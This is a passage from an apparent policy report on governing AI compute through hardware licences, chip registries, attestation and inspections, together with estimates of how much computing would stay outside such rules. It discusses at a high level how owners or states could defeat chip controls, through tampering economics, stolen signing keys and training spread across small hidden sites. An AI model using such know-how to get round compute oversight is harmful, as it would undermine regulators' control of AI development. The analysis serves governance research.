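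The most ambitious design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, from a 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. It adds a *guarantee processor* to each AI chip, or to a small group of chips, and seals them together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. It can sign claims about the chip's work and enforce rules. For example, it could block any computation above a certain size unless the owner holds a current licence, or stop a chip that cannot show it is near a trusted server.

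FlexHEGs could also receive new rules after sale. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each guarantee processor might require an update about every three months and would block the chip if the owner did not install it. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner alone or a group of states acting together could set the rules. An ownership rule would need an authority that the owner could not overrule.

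Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security or simpler rules. They also accept that flexHEGs could govern only the most advanced AI systems. A licence requirement for very large computations would apply to a laboratory training a leading model, but it would not cover an agent that runs on one machine. An exemption for small purchases would leave the same gap.

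Ansari compares the flexHEG with two other ways of metering and limiting a chip's work.

| Design | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of small circuits across the chip each check the licence | An attacker has to defeat many of them | No single protective boundary |
| Guarantee processor (flexHEG) | One separate processor in a sealed enclosure checks everything | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
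| Existing performance counters | New limits on counters that chips such as the H100 already have | Cheapest | Weakest against a determined attacker |

Ten thousand off-switches would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, since each needs fewer than 40,000. Ansari suggests first adapting the existing counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and keeping the sealed guarantee processor for situations that need more assurance.

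None of this will be ready soon. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a full version. Widespread use would take another four years. If a firm began in January 2027, the first chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031 and come into widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the new hardware.

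The commercial pressure to build it is also uncertain. Petrie and colleagues expected demand from companies that want to protect their models and from American export controls. One of the rules they had in mind, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, would have required extensive security at some foreign data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Its requirement for neoclouds is compatible with that position, because Fleet Intelligence still cannot stop a chip.

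## How secure hardware holds up against the person who has it

A chip that enforced an ownership rule would have to resist tampering by the person who has it. Secure enclaves, the closest product now on sale, face a weaker threat. For example, a bank that rents a cloud server wants to keep its data from other customers, outside hackers and perhaps a dishonest technician at the cloud company. The company mostly cooperates, because it wants to keep the bank's business and its own reputation. By contrast, someone evading an ownership mandate has the chip on his workbench, can work on it for months and may gain thousands of dollars by defeating it.

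### What the makers promise

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks and "basic" physical ones, such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, among the attacks that Nvidia's protected mode should resist. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, such as a host cutting a customer's power. Nvidia aims to stop the host from reading or altering the customer's work, not from using the chip without permission.

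The protection now covers more chips than it did when Petrie and colleagues described its limits. On Blackwell GPUs, it can extend to eight chips in one server and encrypt the traffic between them. That is enough for a large model on one machine, but not for a training cluster.

Nvidia's protected mode also depends on a server processor from Intel or AMD. Intel (2026) rates its memory protection separately against software and physical attacks. Intel's stronger mode adds a cryptographic check on the data.

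| Protection of memory | Software attack | Physical attack, standard mode | Physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data passed off as new | Yes | No | No |

### The security record since 2025

Academic work published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can undermine attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said their work also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's design relies on those processors.

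Neither processor maker treated this as a fault to repair. AMD rules out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because the product does not cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand. Either way, an ownership mandate would need protection against physical attacks, which neither maker claims to provide.

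In response to earlier findings that year, Intel advised anyone relying on a machine to understand how well it is physically protected. Owners can help by showing which machines' certificates they hold. A hospital can follow this advice by renting from a large cloud company that guards its buildings. The advice is much less useful to a regulator, who would have to know and trust whoever holds a chip before relying on the chip's signature.

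More weaknesses became public in 2026, and the makers' response again depended on whether they had promised to protect against that kind of attack. In April, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a dishonest host forge attestation reports on AMD processors without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD, which had known about the flaw since August 2025, issued firmware updates because its design was supposed to resist a dishonest host.

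A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer can check a genuine enclave and still end up sending data to a compromised machine, because the check covers the software and not the server's location (SC Media, *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. An inspector of AI chips could face a similar problem if a registered machine responded to the checks while an unregistered one ran the computation.

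In September, researchers from KU Leuven, Google and two other institutions disclosed an attack that requires brief physical access, equipment costing less than $200 and control of the server's software. It can forge attestation on Intel's newer enclaves but has a more limited effect on AMD's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. No simple software patch can fix it, and both companies placed it outside their threat models. Intel's April table had already listed the relevant protection as absent.

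Weak hardware also stays in use for years. Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX, its older enclave technology, after the next generation of Xeon processors. It will support existing machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, and did not cite security as the reason. Ansari considers SGX's long series of flaws a warning about how hard it is to secure enclaves in practice.

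### Game consoles and the mining limit

Companies have tried for decades to restrict devices that their customers own. Console makers earn much of their money from games, so they try to stop owners from running copied or unapproved software. In 2021, during a cryptocurrency boom, Nvidia tried to keep graphics cards available to gamers by halving the speed at which new cards could mine Ethereum.

| Restriction | On sale from | How long it held | How it failed |
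|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360, copied games | November 2005 | Less than a year | One console at a time |
| PlayStation 3, unapproved software | November 2006 | About four years | All at once, through a signing key |
| Xbox One, unapproved software | November 2013 | More than ten years | No general defeat in that time |
| Nintendo Switch, unapproved software | March 2017 | About a year | A flaw in every console sold so far |
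| Nvidia's mining limit | February 2021 | Three weeks on one model, about 15 months in full | All at once, through software |

The mining limit first failed when Nvidia released a test version of its software that accidentally lifted the limit on the first model. Miners could recover part of the lost speed on other cards during 2021, and almost all of it by May 2022, just by downloading a program.

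Sony made a mistake in producing digital signatures for the PlayStation 3, and outsiders used it to work out the secret key Sony used to approve software. They could then approve their own programs for any console that had not received Sony's later update. Owners who refused the update could still run such programs but lost access to the online service.

The Switch's flaw was in permanent memory, so Nintendo could not fix the more than 15 million consoles it had already sold. It corrected the design in new consoles from mid-2018. To exploit the flaw, owners of old consoles each had to modify their own, which was easy once the method was public.

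The Xbox One shows that a restriction on a device can last for years even when the buyer has the device. Microsoft engineered the console carefully, but it also reduced the motive to attack it by letting owners run their own programs in a developer mode for a small fee. It is hard to tell how much each of these helped. An ownership mandate would offer a similar lawful alternative, because anyone willing to give a name could use a chip freely. Fewer people would have a reason to attack the chips than there are console hobbyists, but some of them would have far more money.

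### One chip at a time, or all at once

Most of the cost of defeating a restriction may lie in finding the method or in applying it. If *R* is the cost of finding a method, *c* the cost of applying it to each chip and *n* the number of chips, then

average cost per freed chip = *R* / *n* + *c*

Suppose a group spends $5 million on research and then $2,000 on each chip. Freeing a single chip costs about $5 million. With 1,000 chips, the average falls to $7,000, and with 100,000 chips to $2,050. If somebody publishes the method, everyone else pays only $2,000 per chip.

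That is a small sum for a chip that costs $25,000. Spread over 32,000 hours of use in four years, it adds about 6 cents an hour. The criminal group in the earlier example would pay up to $10.45 an hour, and the illegal market price is already $3, so defeating the chip's security would have to cost about $240,000 per chip to price the group out.

Labour may be a tighter limit than money. If each chip takes ten hours to alter, one technician could finish an eight-chip server in two weeks, and six technicians could finish the roughly 1,100 chips that the state-backed laboratory needs in a year. If better protection raises that to 200 hours per chip in a specialist laboratory, the larger project would need 110 people for a year. Ansari judges that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips individually by the most demanding methods. Strong chip protection could therefore prevent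 someone from building a secret training cluster while still allowing them to build one secret server.

When one secret controls every chip, *c* falls almost to zero and the restriction fails everywhere at once. The licensing authority's private key would be such a secret, because anyone who stole it could sign a licence for any chip. Nvidia's firmware also depends on shared keys. According to Nvidia, the H100 runs only firmware that the company has signed, and a verifier checks the GPU's attestation report against a single Nvidia root certificate. Someone who stole the firmware key might be able to sign altered firmware for every chip that accepts that key.

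Signing keys do get stolen. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in February 2022 leaked certificates the company had used to sign software, and criminals then used them to make malware look genuine. The hackers also demanded that Nvidia remove its mining limit, so the limit had become a reason to attack the company.

Ansari thinks the more serious threat from a state is that it could plant a hidden weakness in chips during design, manufacture or packaging. Doing so successfully once would affect an entire production run, and the chips would look normal to buyers.

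Designers can reduce the damage by giving each chip its own key, so that extracting one key lets an attacker imitate only that chip. They can also require several authorities to sign each licence. Even if every key stays secure, a flaw in the circuit that checks the licence could affect every chip of the same model.

### Seals, inspections and cancelled keys

Since no chip is likely to withstand every attack, Ansari proposes a lower standard. Commercial users and well-funded private groups would find it more expensive to defeat the hardware than to comply, and a state that attacked its own chips would leave evidence for inspectors to find. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals and records rather than unbreakable containers.

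Complying with an ownership rule means giving up anonymity as well as paying any fee, and the criminal group valued its anonymity at $10,000. Hardware that costs $2,000 to defeat would satisfy Ansari's test for a firm that wants to avoid a $500 registration fee, but not for this group.

Protective enclosures can make tampering more difficult and easier to detect. In the sealed design of Petrie and colleagues, an intrusion erases the chip's secrets and can permanently disable it. If false alarms destroyed one $25,000 chip in 1,000 each year, honest owners would lose an average of $25 per chip per year. Repairs would also be harder, because technicians would have to avoid triggering the seal.

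A broken seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its operator has altered 100 of them. An inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided that the examination always detects the alteration. If the test destroys the chips, the inspection destroys 3% of the site's stock, worth $7.5 million. If the operator has altered only eight chips, enough for one server, the same inspection has about a 20% chance of finding at least one.

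Inspectors also need to know where to go. An owner could report a server as stolen or scrapped and then run it in a locked room. The registry could require owners to hand over scrapped chips, but they could still claim theft. Ansari rates physical inspection as feasible today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Revoking the certificate of an altered or copied chip works only if the chip needs something from a party that checks for revoked certificates. In 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s from its online service, perhaps as many as a million according to press reports, but their owners could still play copied games offline. The owner of an altered AI chip may lose even less, since the chip can run a downloaded model without contacting its maker. Revocation would keep the chip from being accepted as an approved one in a legitimate data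 centre, but its owner could still run an agent on it privately.

If the authority's own signing key leaks, the authority can either leave the key valid and let anyone use it, or revoke it and also stop chips with honest owners. Idling one million chips that rent for $2 an hour would lose $48 million of computing a day. Chips could hold several spare public keys, with the matching private keys in separate vaults, so that the authority could switch keys after a leak. The switch would still have to reach every chip, and an owner who wanted to keep using the leaked key would try to block it.

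Fixing some failures would require new hardware. Ansari notes that makers build parts of the cryptography directly into the circuits, so if the underlying method becomes unsafe, an update can't replace it. Quantum computers may eventually threaten the signature methods in current licence designs.

### The dispute over backdoors

Whoever controls a chip's licence can stop the chip, which is a danger even if no owner cheats. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building kill switches and extensive tracking into its AI chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulator summoned the company's executives over alleged "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20.

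Nvidia denied the accusation and, in its answer, opposed American proposals for such controls. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure for everything that depends on the chips, including medical scanners and air traffic systems. It compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the American government in 1993 that gave officials a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the government's access undermined users' confidence.

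Nvidia is right about the risk, though it also has a commercial interest, because controls that worry foreign buyers could cost it sales. An attacker who could stop 100,000 rented chips would cost their owners $4.8 million a day and could demand a ransom. A hostile government could disable AI systems at a rival country's hospitals or power companies if those systems depended on the chips.

The Clipper comparison is weaker because a licence check need not give anyone access to the customer's data, and its design could be public. It could also work without a remote command, because a licence expires if nobody renews it. The 60-day margin described earlier would keep lawful chips running through a brief attack on the renewal service, but it would also keep a criminal's chip running for a while after the authority decided not to renew its licence. Ansari describes an existing proposal to slow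 a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its speed, which would avoid a complete shutdown but still make most large AI work impractical.

China's regulator also questioned whether Nvidia's later location-checking software could serve as a backdoor, although that software was optional and could not disable a chip, according to TRT World. Security specialists told the broadcaster that location checks can work without exposing customers' data. Even with technical safeguards, a foreign government may refuse to depend on American permission to run its computers. Sharing control among several governments would make the arrangement more acceptable, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

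### What is feasible

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. The table lists those that matter most for tying chips to owners. Some appear twice because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Prototypes or products work | Cloud billing records, account suspension, physical inspection, export controls |
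| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, software location checks, attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware, attestation that resists a state holding the chip |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Joint control by several governments, political acceptance of remote shutdown |

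A government could therefore soon identify the owners of chips whose holders cooperate. Forcing an unwilling holder to comply would require mechanisms that nobody has built yet. Ansari advises governments to fund the research before passing laws that assume it has succeeded, because unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility.

Ansari based the ratings on a personal reading of published work, not a survey of engineers, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari acknowledges that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret.

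Waiting is also risky, because governments can require new features in chips only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all the advanced ones. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new factories elsewhere and better methods of spreading training across many sites erode this leverage by about 2032. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036. Hardware licences could therefore arrive too late, since the earlier estimate puts their widespread use in mid-2032 at the soonest.

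## How much computing would stay outside the rules

A mandate that applied only to new chips would not cover chips already sold, consumer graphics cards and personal computers, chips made in countries that did not adopt it, or new chips that smugglers diverted. Nobody has counted any of these, so their size has to be inferred from estimates of chip sales, and their future share from assumptions about growth.

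### The chips already sold

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The sales figure matters more for a mandate to add security hardware to new chips, because chips still in a warehouse when the rule took effect would also lack that hardware.

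Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Most of the error ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The conversion to H100-equivalents also relies on manufacturers' specified speeds, which chips do not always reach in practice.

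A regulator could easily find the owners of most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies could register their old chips, but the chips would still run without a licence.

New hardware might one day change that. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classified such mechanisms as having no working prototype.

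### Consumer hardware and foreign chips

Epoch counts specialised AI chips from five large designers and leaves out the graphics cards in gaming computers. There seems to be no good estimate of those cards' AI capacity. As an illustration, 100 million cards, each with a twentieth of an H100's speed, would equal 5 million H100s, a tenth of the specialised stock.

That total overstates their usefulness. A good gaming card has perhaps 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory, compared with 80 on an H100, so it can run only small models. The cards are also scattered across millions of homes. Registering them would be more like SIM registration than a chip registry, because the devices are cheap, numerous and often resold. A mandate would almost certainly exempt them, along with laptops and phones.

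China would be the largest gap if it stayed outside the rules. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. A tenth of the assumed stock would be 5 million H100-equivalents. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because data are limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

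China's own production is still small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2024 Huawei sold chips equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or about 3% of the compute sold by the five designers Epoch tracks. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

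Diverted chips are a smaller group so far. Epoch's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Some of these may already be included in China's 10%, so adding the two figures could double-count them.

### A three-year projection

A chip is *unbound* if the mandate does not tie it to an owner. Suppose every chip is unbound when the mandate begins, total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and no chip wears out. After three years, total capacity is 2.5³, or about 15.6 times the original. The old chips now make up 6.4% of that capacity, although their number has not changed.

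Some new chips will also escape. If *g* is the yearly growth factor, *t* the number of years and *L* the share of new capacity that leaks, then

unbound share = 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> + *L* × (1 − 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>)

With a 2% leak, 8.3% of computing would be outside the rules after three years. That share consists of the original 50 million H100-equivalents and another 14.6 million that leaked.

The growth rate makes a large difference. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023, and that the total stock tripled during 2025. An older estimate put the stock's average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. The table applies these rates and adds a case in which chipmakers' annual sales stay at their level from the year before the mandate.

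| Growth of total capacity | Total after three years (H100-equivalents) | Unbound share, no leak | Unbound share, 2% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly sales | 140 million | 36% | 37% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 781 million | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 879 million | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 3-fold a year | 1.35 billion | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 3.3-fold a year | 1.80 billion | 2.8% | 4.7% |

The old chips would therefore become a small share of total computing only if the boom continued. Epoch sees some signs of slower growth, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

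At 2.5-fold annual growth, leaked chips would overtake the old stock after a little more than four years. From then on, the unbound share would depend mainly on how well the authorities prevented diversion. Delaying the mandate by two years would raise the number of unbound H100-equivalents at its start from 50 million to more than 310 million.

Chips wear out. If a fifth of the remaining old chips stopped working each year, about half would be left after three years, making up 3.3% of the total. If every chip lasted exactly four years, 60% of the old stock would still be running after three years, because most of it was less than a year old at the start, and none would be running after four. However, a mandate might delay retirement, because an old chip that needed no licence would be worth more to anyone who wanted to avoid licensing.

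Improvements in software work the other way. Each year, new training methods and better data cut the computing needed to develop an equally capable model to about a third, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If that continued for three years, the old stock could do 27 times as much useful training as when the mandate began. People could then do more with the unbound share, although its size would not change because registered chips would benefit equally.

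Software might improve more slowly if governments also restricted AI research. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes a rate of only 50% a year in that case, which would multiply the old stock's useful work by 3.4 over three years.

Old chips may become obsolete sooner for running agents. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Its measure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the old chips would provide only about 1% of it after three years.

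Registering the old chips on paper could bring many of them under the rules immediately. The five large companies hold 71% of the original stock, China holds 10%, and other owners hold the remaining 19%, or 9.5 million H100-equivalents. If China stayed outside the rules, but the five companies registered all their chips and the other owners registered nine-tenths of theirs, 950,000 H100-equivalents would remain unregistered in the participating countries, less than 2% of the original stock.

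### What the remaining chips could do

Even this small remainder would be more than enough to run a powerful model. The largest open-weight models released in 2025 had about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. At four bits per parameter, such a model takes up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the model and leave some memory for running it. The 950,000 unbound H100-equivalents would be enough for almost 119,000 such servers.

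An unregistered server could run a model only months behind the best commercial ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier at four months. Epoch later measured a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Someone running the best open model on a hidden server would therefore have roughly the hacking ability that the leading companies offered half a year earlier. Newer open models may need a more expensive server with more memory, but they would not need a data centre.

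Running thousands of agents takes more equipment, but how much depends on how busy they are. Agents spend a lot of time waiting for web pages and other tools, so one server can handle many at once. If an eight-chip server could support 50 agents, 10,000 agents would need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. The chips left outside the rules could support almost 600 operations of that size. If each agent needed its own server, 10,000 agents would need 80,000 chips, which only a very large organisation could assemble.

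Training a frontier model is the most demanding task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than all the computing that would stay outside the rules. A single training run takes only part of a company's capacity, and the chips outside the rules would be enough for many runs as large as those in 2025. But these chips would belong to thousands of owners in different places, and a developer would have to bring them together without attracting attention.

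### Training a model at many small sites

Rahman asks whether a developer could train a model without putting all the chips in one place. In *distributed training*, separate sites each train a copy of the same model and periodically use the internet to combine what the copies have learned. If every site is small enough to escape registration, a regulator might not know about a large training run.

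The study assumes a well-funded developer with two years and ordinary broadband. Each site stays below 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration threshold in the literature. That threshold comes from a 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would also ban training above 10²⁴ calculations. Rahman and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Rahman's model reduces the raw amount of computing by two factors:

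useful computing = raw computing × *η* × *χ*

The first factor, *η*, is the fraction left after losses from slow connections and from copies that drift apart. The second, *χ*, allows for models that are too small for the amount of computing used to train them. A small site has only enough memory for a modest model, and training such a model for longer eventually brings little improvement.

In one case, the sites perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. Slow connections and drift between copies of the model reduce this to the equivalent of 10²⁵ in an ordinary data centre, and the poor match between the model and the computing reduces it to 6.4 × 10²⁴. The table shows how costs and results change with the target.

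| Target, in calculations | Comparison | Sites | Hardware cost | Useful computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in the treaty proposal | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 (estimated) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
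| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold and match current frontier models. The first claim follows from the table, but the second is doubtful, because a hidden run with as much computing as GPT-5 would yield less than a third of that in useful computing. Between the EU threshold and the Californian one, the cost rises more than 120-fold, while useful computing only slightly more than triples. Rahman replies that the second factor is too harsh, because developers deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. That defence covers moderate cases, but the two largest runs train their models on 31 and 51 times the efficient amount of data.

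The larger figures are also extrapolations. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, about 1/200 as many as the largest case in the table. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but some projections use up to 250 times as many. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that all sites finish their work on time. Rahman considers the basic finding about thresholds robust but the exact values uncertain above 10²⁶ calculations.

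Better software would bring older frontier models within reach of small budgets. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years matching GPT-5's training run would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Judging by the table, that would need no more than seven sites and $6.3 million. This estimate assumes the hidden developer learns the new methods, and it leaves out the later training that makes a model useful as an agent.

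By then, leading training runs would be much larger. Rahman cites figures showing that spending on these runs grows 3.5-fold a year and the computing that a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold. At those rates, the computing used in leading runs grows about 4.8-fold a year, or 110-fold in three years. Secret developers could therefore reproduce old capabilities without keeping up with new ones.

These results are mainly a reason to avoid exemptions in an ownership mandate. A rule that covered every AI chip would make even the smallest of these sites illegal, while a rule with a size threshold would leave them all lawful. Old chips are a complication because a developer can combine unregistered old chips with registered new ones in a single run.

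Rahman also rates possible countermeasures. A chip registry with location checks scores "high" against private groups and "medium" against states. Rewards for informants score "high" against private groups but "low" against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach state employees. Short-notice inspections score "medium" against both. A registration threshold based on memory as well as speed also scores "medium" against both, and would raise the cost of the 10²⁵ case by about half. Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic because it would be ineffective, and limiting everyone's bandwidth because it would place an extreme burden on the public.

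### Finding a hidden site

A site's electricity use grows with the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. On that basis, each H100 adds about 1.4 kilowatts.

| Chips at one site | Power | Average American homes using as much | Price of the chips at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kilowatts | 9 | $200,000 |
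| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,100 | $25 million |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 11,000 | $250 million |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 110,000 | $2.5 billion |

An electricity company could hardly overlook a new customer using 140 megawatts, since it would have to plan the connection years ahead. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so the building would need large cooling equipment, which satellite photographs can show. Ansari notes that infrared cameras can also detect the heat of undeclared data centres. None of these signs would reveal an eight-chip server.

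Detection probably starts to fail somewhere between these extremes, but nobody has established at what size. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power monitoring would misidentify another business as an AI training site. Those errors matter because hidden sites would be rare. Suppose a country has 20,000 sites that each use more than a megawatt, and ten of them conceal AI chips. A test that identified 95% of the hidden sites and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag about 410 sites, of which nine or ten would have hidden chips. Inspectors could visit that many, but if they also tested every site using more than 20 kilowatts, there would be too many false alarms to check.

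Outsiders struggle to find even sites that nobody is hiding. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimated that its dataset of large sites, built from public information, covered 26% of global AI computing capacity, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. A government could find many more sites with electricity records and inspection powers, but only on its own territory.

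Investigators can also trace spending. A company that spends $441 million on chips, buildings and staff without an obvious business will probably attract questions from its bank or suppliers. Rahman compares splitting this spending among many small sites to splitting cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit, a practice banks already look for. But a $200,000 server is an ordinary business expense, and an old one bought second-hand may leave few records.

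Informants are likewise most useful against large operations. Suppose each site needs two workers and each worker has a 1% chance of reporting the operation in a given year. With 625 sites and 1,250 workers, a report within the year is almost certain if the workers decide independently. With two sites and four workers, the chance is 4%, and those workers are more likely to be friends. Informants would therefore miss the same small operations that use too little power to detect.

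Rahman argues that evidence from one site can lead inspectors to the rest, and cites American and Russian nuclear inspections as a precedent. The New START treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, enough to follow up strong leads but far too few to search at random.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to find secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so counting them at the factory is manageable. They also warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, each group using about seven megawatts, could work together on a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres too. Factory tracking works for chips that are registered when they are made, but does much less for those that left the factory before tracking began.

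### Checking a declared site

Once an operator has declared a data centre, inspectors know where to go and what should be there. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple check in which inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could do this immediately if operators let them in.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Under *compute accounting*, the operator records every job, and inspectors check enough of the record to show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to run a forbidden job. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 85 million, 2.6 million remain. That is too few to hide the project of the state-backed laboratory in the earlier examples, which needed ten million, but enough for 2,600 of the criminal groups that need 1,000 each.

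Inspectors could verify some of the record by rerunning a sample of jobs on computers that both sides trust, but such computers do not yet exist. Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not exchange enough data to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

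*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on its outside connections computes hashes, or digital fingerprints, of all the traffic and gives them to the inspectors, while the operator stores the traffic itself. Inspectors can later pick any fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether a declared job produced it. The inspectors never see the customer's data, and the operator cannot substitute other data without changing the fingerprint.

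Random checks make this practical. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. They have not built one, and the design depends on separate physical monitoring to ensure that no cable or radio link bypasses it.

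Random checks work because inspectors hold a fingerprint of every message and can choose freely among them. They have no fingerprints from a hidden site, and Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared computing out of their design. An operator could pass every check at a declared data centre while running a second, hidden one elsewhere.

Inspectors could learn how many chips were missing by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, just as auditors could compare those records with Fleet Intelligence enrolments. Epoch's estimates could not replace the sales records, because their margin of error is many times larger than the 950,000 H100-equivalents in the example. Even if the sales records were accurate, the missing chips would include some that had been scrapped, and inspectors would still have to find the rest.
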